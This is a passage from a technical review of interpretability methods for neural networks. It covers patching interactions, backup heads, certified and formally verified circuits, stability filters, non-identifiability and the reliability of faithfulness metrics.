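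Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu fitted a straight line to three points for each head and used it to predict the points in between. Of 40 averages at those in-between points, 38 were within two standard errors of the line. They acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. In larger models on a true-or-false task, a curve predicted the in-between points clearly better than a line did, although the difference was small in absolute terms.

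If the line for L10H7 also holds for smaller steps, moving the Name Movers 5% of the way to the other prompt would change L10H7's contribution by about 0.09. Weak noise could then reorder closely ranked heads without any sudden switch. But the smallest step tested was 25%, and random noise would mostly move the Name Movers in directions unrelated to the names.

### Patching substitutes together

If single scores hide what two components do, the researcher can patch both at once. For components A and B,

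joint score = score of A + score of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is positive when each component matters more once the other is gone, as with substitutes, and negative when each matters less, as with two steps of a chain. In the toy model, patching m1 and m2 together gives a joint score of 1.00, while their separate scores add up to 0.10, so the cross-interaction is 0.90. With or without the noise, the joint score is 1.00 and the pair ranks above m3, although the rank of m1 alone depends on the noise.

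Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pair in the Greater-Than circuit. Patching MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and patching MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but patching both lowers it by 1.107. The earlier study of this circuit described the first few MLPs mainly as a chain, which would have produced a negative cross-interaction.

Patching a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. In the IOI experiment, patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works, but they push towards the wrong name once it is patched, so patching them too recovers some of the logit difference. It would therefore be misleading to call those heads helpful or harmful without saying which other components were intact.

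Negative interactions are a reasonable place to start looking for substitutes, but they don't identify the substitute. Patching the Name Movers barely changes the score of L10H10, which has an interaction of −0.368, but makes the score of L10H2 grow sixfold, even though its interaction is only −0.074. The interaction formula compares a head with the whole rest of the model, so it can miss a relationship with one particular group or suggest one that doesn't exist.

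Gong and colleagues search for substitutes more directly by removing a known group of heads, scoring every other head again, and ranking the heads by how much their effect has grown. This takes only two runs per head on each prompt, plus two shared runs. The method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best of their methods that scored heads only in the intact model did so 67% of the time. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% figure dropped to 40%, so the method isn't simply finding heads that react to any disturbance.

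The 94% probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. Wang and colleagues selected the backup heads by removing the same Name Movers and seeing what changed, so the test partly repeats the procedure that produced the answers it is scored against. A benchmark whose backup heads came from another kind of evidence would be more convincing.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort edges by whether they matter in each patching direction. If an edge matters only when they patch it in the clean run, they treat it as one of several edges that must all work. If it matters only when they restore it in the corrupted run, they treat it as one of several that can substitute for each other. The effects of edges that matter in both directions add up.

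On IOI in GPT-2 small, edges classed as substitutes nearly always came from heads with the same function. Removing one such edge changed the output very little, as expected for substitutes. Circuits that used both directions also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges per circuit, two ACDC circuits differed by about 22 fewer edges on average when ACDC used both directions than when it used only the clean run.

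This supports the idea that some unstable selections come from arbitrary choices between substitutes. However, the labels depend on where the researcher draws the cutoff in each direction. An edge just above one cutoff and just below the other would look like a substitute even if its effect simply added to the rest. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem, but can't remove it, by keeping the same number of edges in both directions. Two labels also can't describe a head like L10H7, which does harm in one state of the model and helps in another.

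### Checking whether an interaction caused the change

When noise changes an exact ranking, the researcher can look for an interaction as follows:

1. Compute the component score and the restoration score of every component, with and without noise, on the same prompts. For the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, this takes 314 runs per version of a pair instead of 158.
2. Subtract the restoration score from the component score to get the interaction, and see which of the two terms changed. For m1 in the toy model, the restoration score stays at 1.00 and the interaction moves from −0.90 to −0.80.
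3. List possible partners of the components that moved. They may have the same known function, or their scores may grow when the researcher removes the component.
4. Patch each suspected group together, again with and without noise. If the joint score holds while the single scores change, the group is a better unit to rank than its members.

A change in the interaction doesn't prove that the component is unaffected, because the interaction also depends on the component's own output. The researcher should also compare the component's activations with and without noise. For m1 they are identical, which shows that the noise doesn't affect it, but a real head's activations will always change a little.

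A group of three heads will often score higher than a single head just because it contains more of the model, so the researcher should compare it with random groups of three heads from the same layers. The researcher should also choose the groups on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise, they can easily keep merging components until some combination looks stable by chance.

Testing every group of components is feasible only for a short list. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all of them for ten IOI heads, using five samples of prompts, in about 21 minutes on a single CPU. Heads with the same role mostly acted as substitutes for one another. Twenty heads have over a million subsets, so a researcher would have to settle for testing pairs and groups with a plausible shared function.

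A search for backup circuits sometimes finds none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed each model's circuit for telling living from non-living things and ran the same search on what was left. In all four models, the best replacement circuits recovered almost none of the original behaviour. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges, but the result is still a good reason not to attribute every unstable rank to a hidden backup.

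If the researcher finds substitutes, they should report the group's joint score next to its members' scores and mark the members' individual ranks as unreliable. For the toy model, that means reporting 1.00 for m1 and m2 together and 0.15 for m3, and saying that the order of m1 and m3 depends on m2.

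## Selecting components with a guarantee of stability

Explaining why each component moved takes a lot of work, and sometimes a researcher only needs a list of stable components. Two methods published in 2026 attach a mathematical guarantee to such a list, though not to the order of its components. Certified Circuits guarantees that a component keeps most of its support when a few prompts change. Formal verification guarantees that a given circuit gives nearly the same output as the full model for every input in a small region.

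### Voting with some of the prompts deleted

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from any method that turns a set of prompts into a circuit, and put a vote around it:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p_del, independently of the others.
2. Run the selection on the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this with new random deletions, and count how often each component makes it into the circuit.
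4. Label a component "in" if it makes the circuit in more than a share τ of the reruns, "out" if it misses the circuit in more than a share τ, and "undecided" otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the components labelled "in". At τ = 0.95, a head with 99% of the votes is "in" and a head with 1% is "out". A head with 70% is undecided, although an ordinary top-n list might well include it. Bootstrap selection frequencies come from a similar count, but they don't guarantee anything about other sets of prompts.

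The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from *RS-Del* (2023), a method for recognizing malicious software even after an attacker has edited the file. The argument is easiest to follow for replacements. If the researcher replaces r prompts, a rerun can only change if at least one of those r prompts survives the deletion. In a share p_del^r of the reruns, none of them survives, and the circuit is the same as before. A component that had a share μ of the votes therefore still has at least

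μ − 1 + p_del^r

As long as this is above one half, the majority can't change. Setting μ to τ and solving for r gives the formula.

With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, one replacement can lower the share to 0.95 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.55. Two can lower it to 0.31, which is below 0.5, so r = 1. To reach r = 5 at the same τ, p_del⁵ has to be at least 0.55, so each rerun must delete about 89% of the data. With 50 prompts, each rerun would keep about five or six.

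The vote shares are estimates, so Anani and colleagues test each label on 1,000 reruns and correct for the number of components. The labels then hold with 99.9% confidence. The correction is strict enough that, with 3,840 components and τ = 0.95, a component needs about 98% of the 1,000 votes to be labeled "in".

The reruns can be fast if the selection averages one score per prompt, because the researcher can store those scores and leave some out of the average each time. On an image classifier, 1,000 reruns took 2.4 seconds this way, compared with 1.0 second for a single selection and about 17 minutes for 1,000 full reruns.

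### What the vote guarantees

Anani and colleagues prove that a certified component keeps its majority within the radius, but not that its share stays above τ. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" within the radius.

The difference can matter after a single edit. Suppose the selection picks a certain head from every subset of the prompts except those containing one unusual prompt, which gives other heads enormous scores. Without that prompt, the head gets every vote. Once the researcher swaps the unusual prompt in, that prompt is kept in 40% of the reruns (at p_del = 0.6), and the head's share of the votes drops to 60%. The head still has a majority, but it is now undecided and is no longer in the certified circuit.

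A component that receives every vote is guaranteed to stay certified after r edits only if p_del^r is above τ. With τ = 0.90 and p_del = 0.99, this guarantee covers up to 10 edits, while the published radius is 50. The safe reading of the certificate is that an "in" component won't lose its majority within r edits.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the underlying selection method. A single run of that method on the full set of prompts, without voting, can still produce a different list after one edit. Voting does not correct a consistent error in a gradient estimate either.

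This guarantee can't usefully cover input noise. Adding noise to all n prompts counts as replacing all of them, so the radius would have to be at least n. The formula would then require p_del^n, the share of reruns in which every prompt is deleted, to be at least 1.5 − τ, which is more than one half. The majority result would be stable only because most reruns contained no data.

### Accuracy, size and overlap

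Anani and colleagues tested the vote on ResNet-101, an image classifier, and on GPT-2 small. In ResNet-101, the components are 3,840 feature channels. For each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found a circuit from 50 photographs, set all other channels to zero and measured how often the circuit named the right class. They used τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6 throughout. The "ordinary" circuits below come from one run of the same selection method without a vote, and the percentages in brackets are the share of channels that the circuit keeps:

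| Photographs | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, unfamiliar objects | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because each circuit belongs to one class and is tested only on pictures from that class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. That would explain how a circuit can score 94% on ImageNet-A when the full model scores 7%. On ImageNet-O, the certified circuits score 98% even though, according to the paper, the pictures show objects from outside the classifier's categories. A fairer test would also test each circuit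 on pictures from other classes. The ImageNet row has another weakness, because it uses the same photographs to find the circuits and to test them.

The gains also depend on which scoring method the vote is applied to. When Anani and colleagues scored channels by activation or by rank, accuracy on ImageNet rose by only one or two points. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on any dataset.

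The threshold seems to help beyond the effect of averaging. Circuits chosen by a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 reruns, which keeps every channel with more than half the votes, were better than the ordinary circuits and clearly worse than the certified ones on all five sets of photographs.

For GPT-2 small, the components are edges and EAP-IG makes the selection. The tasks are IOI, a harder version with longer prompts, and a variant of Greater-Than with a single right year. The shifted prompts contain added distractions, such as a clause about a different object:

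| Task | τ | p_del | r | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| IOI-Hard | 0.85 | 0.99 | 42 | 100% (20%) | 100% (12.5%) |
| Greater-Than | 0.90 | 0.99 | 50 | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |
| IOI, shifted | 0.85 | 0.95 | 8 | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| IOI-Hard, shifted | 0.85 | 0.99 | 42 | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
| Greater-Than, shifted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 59 | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

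Here the certified circuits are mainly smaller, not more accurate. For each row, the researchers tried nine combinations of τ and p_del and reported the one with the highest accuracy, choosing the smaller circuit in a tie, so the settings differ between rows. Where accuracy is 100%, this rule favors small circuits, so part of the reduction in size may come from tuning. The certified circuits are also still large. Thirteen percent of the edges is about 4,200, while the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the same model had around 20.

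The large radii also depend on how the reruns handle empty samples. Each task has 100 prompts, so at p_del = 0.99 an average of one prompt survives, and 37% of the samples are empty. If an empty sample selected nothing, no edge could get more than 63% of the votes, and none could be certified as part of the circuit. The reruns must therefore handle empty samples in some other way. If they redraw them, the argument behind the radius covers only 29 replacements, rather than 50, on Greater-Than with unshifted prompts. Most of the remaining samples contain a single prompt, so the vote mainly measures how often an edge makes the circuit for one prompt on its own. This test is demanding and possibly useful, but it doesn't measure whether the edge has a high average score.

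Anani and colleagues also repeated the search on the shifted photographs and compared the resulting circuits with those from ImageNet. The certified circuits had a higher median Jaccard index than the ordinary ones, and the index varied less between classes, except on ImageNet-O, where it varied widely for both methods. The comparison used the circuit size at which the certified circuits were most accurate relative to the ordinary ones, which may overstate their advantage. Anani and colleagues didn't make this comparison for GPT-2 small. They found circuits using the original prompts and measured only the accuracy of those circuits on the shifted prompts.

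A separate test repeated the vote 40 times on the same photographs with different random deletions, and the average Jaccard index was 0.973. This shows that 1,000 reruns are enough for a steady count on these photographs, but the test did not cover others.

More data makes larger radii practical. With 50 photographs per class, accuracy fell sharply once the radius passed about 3, and the share of undecided channels rose to between 50% and 75%. With 500 photographs per class, accuracy held up to a radius of 11, and fewer than 30% of channels were undecided.

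### Verifying a circuit over a region of inputs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan look for circuits that match the model on every input in a continuous region. The region contains all versions of a few images in which no pixel value changes by more than ε. For every input z in the region, the circuit has to satisfy

|Y_circuit(z) − Y_model(z)| ≤ δ

Y is the logit of the right class, and the circuit runs with everything outside it set to zero.

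To check this, they use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on what a network can output over a whole region of inputs. A verifier normally handles one network at a time, so they join the full model and a second copy, cut down to the circuit, into one larger network with a shared input and two outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ in that region.

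The proof is possible because the model and the circuit share the same input. Suppose the model's logit ranges from 4 to 8 across the region and the circuit's from 3 to 7, but the circuit's is always exactly 1 below the model's. Separate bounds would allow a difference of up to 5, because they would allow the model's highest value to be paired with the circuit's lowest. The joined network preserves the constraint that both values come from the same image.

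The search begins with the whole model and goes through the components in a fixed order, from the last layer back to the first. It removes a component whenever the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the condition. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked the condition only on three sample images. They then tested the resulting circuits over the full region:

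| Network and number of components | ε | δ | Sampled circuits that pass | Average size, sampled and verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 47% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
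| Runway images, 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 10% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits pass, since the search never accepts one that doesn't. The sampled circuits took less than a second each. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. (The paper also gives the size of the digit network as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

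The failure rate of the sampled circuits is the most interesting result, because these circuits agreed with the model on the original images but drifted by more than δ when the images changed very slightly. However, the failure rate depends on the measure. When the condition instead required the right class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled digit circuits passed.

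A small δ in the table doesn't ensure the right answer either, because the condition concerns only one logit. A tolerance of 5.0 on traffic signs is large enough for another class to score higher than the right one.

As the input region grows, the verified circuit soon includes most of the network. At ε = 0.05, the digit circuits kept almost 29 of 34 neurons on average, and at ε = 0.01, the runway circuits kept 7.9 of 8 filters. A guarantee does little to identify which parts matter when the circuit contains nearly the whole model.

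A network can have more than one verified circuit, and these circuits may share no components. Hadad and colleagues construct a toy network with two binary inputs whose output always equals the second input. One component copies the second input, so it reproduces the network's output on every input by itself. Two other components, one carrying the first input and the other recording whether the inputs differ, together also reproduce the output on every input.

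### Why neither method certifies the order

| | Certified Circuits | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Up to r prompts | Every pixel, by up to ε |
| What stays fixed | The model and the selection method | The model, the circuit and the values outside it |
| What the guarantee says | A certified component keeps its majority | The circuit's output stays within δ of the model's |
| How certain it is | 99.9% confidence | Proof, if the verifier finishes |
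| Largest model tested | GPT-2 small, 32,491 edges | An image network with 72 filters |

Suppose a circuit contains heads A and B, and slight noise reverses their order. In the vote, both heads can be in the top set in every rerun, so their labels stay the same. In formal verification, the circuit's output doesn't depend on which of its heads has the higher score. The search removes components by their position in the network, without calculating component scores.

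Some explanations that score pixels come with guarantees about their ranking under input noise. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) averages each pixel's score over noisy copies of the image. It then gives a condition under which one pixel's average stays above another's for every perturbation up to a given length, and a bound on how much of the top set must survive. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) offers a looser guarantee, that the top k pixels stay within the top k₂, where k₂ is larger than k. This looser guarantee would also suit components, because a swap between the tenth and eleventh attention heads wouldn't break it.

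Nobody seems to have published a certificate of this kind for patching scores, but the paired encoding suggests a way to build one. A researcher could join two copies of the model, patch a different component in each and feed both the same noisy input. The verifier would then have to prove that the difference between their outputs, the margin, stays positive. Proving that the top 10 of 72 filters stay on top would take 620 such proofs. With the 45-second limit that Hadad and colleagues set on the search in each proof, the searches would take up to about eight hours in total. Transformers are still very hard to verify, so the approach wouldn't yet help with GPT-2 small.

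The vote could be adapted as well, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings instead of deleting prompts. By the standard result for such votes, a component with more than a share τ of them keeps its majority under any further perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier. For σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, that length is 0.08. A typical noise draw on the Mary prompt is 5.2 long, more than sixty times as much. The certificate would hold even for the worst possible direction, but only for perturbations far smaller than the noise in the vote itself. It would also cover membership of the top set and not the order within it.

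### Keeping what most noisy reruns select

Without a certificate, a researcher can still use the vote as a filter. The procedure reuses the table of scores from the noise test:

1. Score every component on, say, 100 pairs of prompts with 20 noise draws each. For the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, this takes 316,000 runs.
2. For each rerun, take a random half of the pairs and one of the 20 draws for each pair. Average the scores and select the top n components.
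3. Keep the components that make the top n in at least 80% of the reruns, and list those between 20% and 80% as undecided.

The researcher can do any number of reruns from the same table. When each rerun uses half the pairs, differences between prompts affect the results as well as noise. To study noise alone, the researcher can keep all the pairs in every rerun.

Statisticians use a similar filter, called stability selection, to choose variables for a prediction model. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) gives a recommended threshold range of 0.6 to 0.9. The method's advantage, as *Variable selection with error control* (2011) explains, is an upper limit on the expected number of variables selected by mistake. This limit isn't guaranteed to hold for model components, because it applies to random subsets of the data and in practice assumes that all irrelevant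 variables are equally likely to be selected. Attention heads probably violate this assumption, since the scores of some irrelevant heads vary much more than those of others.

The researcher can get a modest statistical guarantee by fixing the prompts and using fresh noise for every rerun. If a head chosen in advance makes the top set in all 59 reruns, the researcher can be 95% confident that it would make the set in more than 95% of future noise draws. Covering all 144 heads at once takes 156 reruns. The guarantee covers random noise at the tested level, not the worst perturbation.

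Another filter that takes little compute uses the signs of the scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) computes EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and drops unstable edges before building the circuit. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. A threshold on the share of samples in which an edge has the same sign avoids dropping every edge that ever changes sign, which would be too strict. An edge with the right sign in 95% of samples has a 40% chance of showing both signs in ten samples, and a 99% chance in a hundred.

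All these filters miss components that matter. In the earlier example with eight heads, C and D scored 0.31 and 0.30. If noise often swaps them, each makes the top three in about half the reruns, and an 80% threshold drops both, leaving only A and B, even though either C or D made the top three in every rerun. The filter drops more components when there are more near-ties. If five heads always make the top ten and ten others share the remaining places equally, the filter returns five heads instead of ten. Substitutes like m1 and m2 in the toy model are especially likely to be dropped.

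Requiring less certainty may add few verified ranks. When Goldwasser and Hooker raised the accepted error rate of their tests from 5% to 20% on the credit data, the median number of ranks they could verify rose from one to two.

The researcher can measure how much performance is lost by filtering by comparing two circuits on prompts not used in the vote. One contains only the components that passed, and the other also contains the undecided ones. If the first restores 60% of the model's logit difference and the second restores 95%, the undecided components include some that the behaviour depends on, possibly a group that can substitute for one another.

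## What can be claimed about which components matter

Researchers use the same kind of ranking to support claims of very different strength, and an instability that ruins one claim can leave another intact. Four claims are common:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| This head mattered on this prompt | Exact patching of one pair of prompts | A score no larger than the variation between identical runs |
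| These heads are the top ten for this source of prompts | Exact scores on a sample of prompts, with rank intervals | A swap across the cutoff |
| This head ranks first | A paired comparison with every other head | Any other head overtaking it |
| This circuit is the mechanism | Faithfulness on new prompts, and tests that rule out rival circuits | Another circuit that explains the behaviour equally well |

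A claim that a head mattered on one prompt needs no sampling, because the score for a single pair of prompts is exact. The claim should name the corrupted prompt and the output measure. Input noise can't refute it. A head that scores 1.2 on the original prompt and 0.1 after slight noise still mattered on the original prompt, although readers who expect the same on similar prompts will be wrong. It is harder to defend the claim that a head did *not* matter, because other heads may have compensated, as they do for L9H9 on IOI.

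A claim about which ten components matter most applies only to prompts from the source that was tested. A model may use different components for other templates, so a top ten found with 15 templates may not hold for a sixteenth.

The claim that a head ranks first can need less evidence than a top-ten claim, even though it sounds stronger. In the earlier example with eight heads, we can safely claim that A ranks first, but not that A, B and C are the top three, because C and D are nearly tied.

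The claim about the mechanism goes beyond what any ranking measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, points out that a component's patching effect has one correct value once the researcher has fixed the model and the intervention. It doesn't follow that the mechanism is located in that component, because the model may have another way to produce the same output.

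### When more data can't decide between circuits

If two samples of prompts give different circuits, a larger sample may resolve the disagreement. Non-identifiability is a separate problem, in which several circuits explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't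 explain these results.

Larger networks had more possible explanations, each consisting of a circuit and a description of its neurons. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

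These counts probably exaggerate the number of real alternatives. A circuit passes if its final yes-or-no answer is right, even if its raw output is quite different from the full network's. The counts also appear to include circuits that are just a smaller working circuit plus idle connections. The 2025 paper acknowledges that large language models may differ from toy networks, but adds that someone would have to show why the problem would disappear at scale.

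*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example. Neurons A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all give the right output on both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Ordinary patching doesn't break the tie either, because when one neuron is patched, the other keeps the output the same, so both score zero.

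A different intervention shows which circuit is correct. If the researcher forces neuron A to 1 while the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but a circuit with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

In their 2026 study of circuit variance, Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. Stable circuits don't rule it out either. If restoring neuron A had a slightly larger effect than restoring neuron B, a method that keeps only the top neuron would choose A from every sample. The Jaccard index would be 1, even though B alone works just as well.

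To tell the two problems apart, the researcher can first repeat the analysis with, say, four times as many prompts. If the reruns now agree, sampling error caused the earlier disagreement. The researcher can then look for alternative circuits by leaving out one or more of the selected components, searching again, and testing the old and new circuits on fresh prompts. If both work, the researcher should report both.

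### When interchangeable components are harmless

It may seem unimportant which of two heads ranks higher if they do the same job. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss a version of this objection, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model, even if other explanations exist. They cite a dispute about interventions that may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Critics argued that the resulting explanations misrepresent the model, and defenders replied that people can still use them to predict its behaviour and manipulate it.

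The objection is right for only some uses of a ranking. In the toy model from the discussion of interactions, m1 and m2 are partial substitutes with component scores of 0.10 and 0. An explanation doesn't need to say which ranks higher, as long as it mentions both. If it names only m1, readers will expect the behaviour to fail without m1, but the output falls by only 0.10.

Pruning removes components to make a model smaller or faster. A researcher can remove either m1 or m2 alone with little effect on the output, so which one ranks higher doesn't matter. But a rule that removes every component with a score of 0.10 or less would remove both, and the output would fall by 1.00.

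Monitoring means watching a component's activation to detect when the model shows a particular behavior. Suppose the model copies a name through one head on some prompts and through a second head on the rest. A monitor on the first head misses every case that uses the second, even though the model still copies the name. An unstable rank is therefore a warning that monitoring one head isn't enough.

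Editing changes what a component computes, for example to update a fact. If another component can substitute for the edited one and still encodes the old fact, the model may keep giving the old answer. An edit may also succeed at a component that did not contribute to the old answer. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a ranking helps to choose where to edit.

### Does the ranking show where to edit?

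Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that retrieve facts and then edited facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing results predict which edits succeed. Adding the tracing effect to a statistical model that already included the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success. Because causal tracing restores several layers at once, the paper also tested editing five layers instead of one, but this didn't strengthen the link between tracing results and edit success.

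The strongest link came from fine-tuning on a task variant whose prompt contains the noised subject, as in causal tracing. Even there, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance, compared with 1.5% in other experiments. This shows that the best place to overwrite a fact can differ from the place where restoring an activation recovers it, which is compatible with the tracing results being correct.

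*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that optimized edits at random locations can be as effective as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the ranking found the right component.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that how well causal tracing identifies the best layers to edit depends on the model. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effects had already declined. Causal tracing, gradient attribution and MLP removal closely agreed with each other in both models, so their agreement on where a model recalls facts did not guarantee that they had found the best layers to edit.

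The correlation of 0.98 in the later paper comes from comparing whole layers, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 result, which concerns whether tracing a particular fact adds anything once the layer is known. A researcher who wants to edit a model should try the edit at several layers and measure the results, as the later paper did.

### Stable but wrong

A ranking can pass every noise test without containing any information about the behaviour. If a researcher ranks GPT-2 small's heads by layer number, starting with the last layer, the top ten excludes the Name Movers in layer 9. But because this method ignores the input, the top ten is the same at every noise level and in every resample, so the Jaccard index and Kendall's τ are both 1.

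Real methods can fail in a similar way, by repeatedly finding similar edges that explain little of the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues searched for agreement circuits in Llama-3.2-1B on new datasets. The circuits they found overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.80 but differed from the full model on 77% of prompts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper proposes checking analyses of neural networks in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights.

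The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers.

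These experiments didn't involve patching, but the test works for any statistic, including the overlap between rankings with and without noise. If b of B random copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If the random copies' top tens are just as stable as the trained model's, the stability comes from the architecture or the prompts, and training has added nothing to it. A significant result still wouldn't show that the top ten is correct.

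Researchers usually check whether a circuit is correct by measuring its faithfulness, but choosing the circuit with the higher score can mean choosing the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same discovery method. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year). Across four tasks, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

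Sampling error may account for many of these reversals. The average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or about three to six of the 300 runs used to measure each circuit. Two circuits with nearly equal results will often swap ranks from one sample of 100 prompts to the next.

Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They made many versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, all the same size, and compared them in pairs. When activations outside the circuit came from other prompts, faithfulness ranked the worse version higher in 4.4% of pairs. When these activations were set to zero, it did so in 53.4% of pairs, which is no better than chance, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

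Geng and colleagues attribute these wrong rankings to the replaced activations, which give the circuit unfamiliar inputs. They took 100 pairs in which the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the original activations. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then had the better score. They tried up to 50 combinations of activations for each pair, which made success more likely, but they counted a combination only if it worked on both sets of prompts.

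Their test also shows how much published circuits differ in quality. The IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99% of prompts, while a circuit for completing Python documentation matched its model on only 34%. Geng and colleagues point out that even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a circuit is the mechanism.

### What a Jaccard index of 0.8 means

In a 2026 study, Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a threshold of a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap sets, but they do not derive it. They recommend that papers add a warning about any circuit that does not meet the threshold.

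For circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.8 means that two reruns share about 89% of their components. Requiring this much overlap catches many circuits that depend on which prompts were sampled. In the bootstrap tests, the only circuit that passed was GPT-2 small's agreement circuit, which has only one edge.

One swap lowers the index more in a small circuit than in a large one, so circuits with the same uncertainty can pass or fail depending on their size. If two tied heads each take the last place in half of the reruns, the index averages 0.75 for a circuit of three heads, which fails. For a circuit of ten, it averages 0.91 and the circuit passes, although the two heads are still equally likely to take tenth place.

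Larger changes can go unnoticed in large circuits. If a circuit of 1,000 edges has an index of 0.8 between reruns, about 111 edges are replaced each time, and these could include every edge that a paper discusses by name. Very large circuits can pass by chance, since two random sets of 130 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have an average index of about 0.82.

The threshold also doesn't specify how many prompts to use. Using more prompts usually makes the circuit more stable, so a circuit that fails with 50 may pass with 500. Drawing more bootstrap sets from the same 50 prompts only makes the average index more precise. And since the bootstrap leaves the wording of each prompt unchanged, a circuit can pass without being tested on any input noise.

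Méloux and colleagues also note that the index treats all edges as equally important. A circuit with a stable core may fail the threshold because its other edges vary, even though the core would support a useful claim. The threshold works best as a warning. If a circuit fails, the paper should name only the components that appear in the circuits from most bootstrap sets. If it passes, the paper should still report the selection frequency of every component it names, along with the circuit size and the number of prompts.

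### An example report

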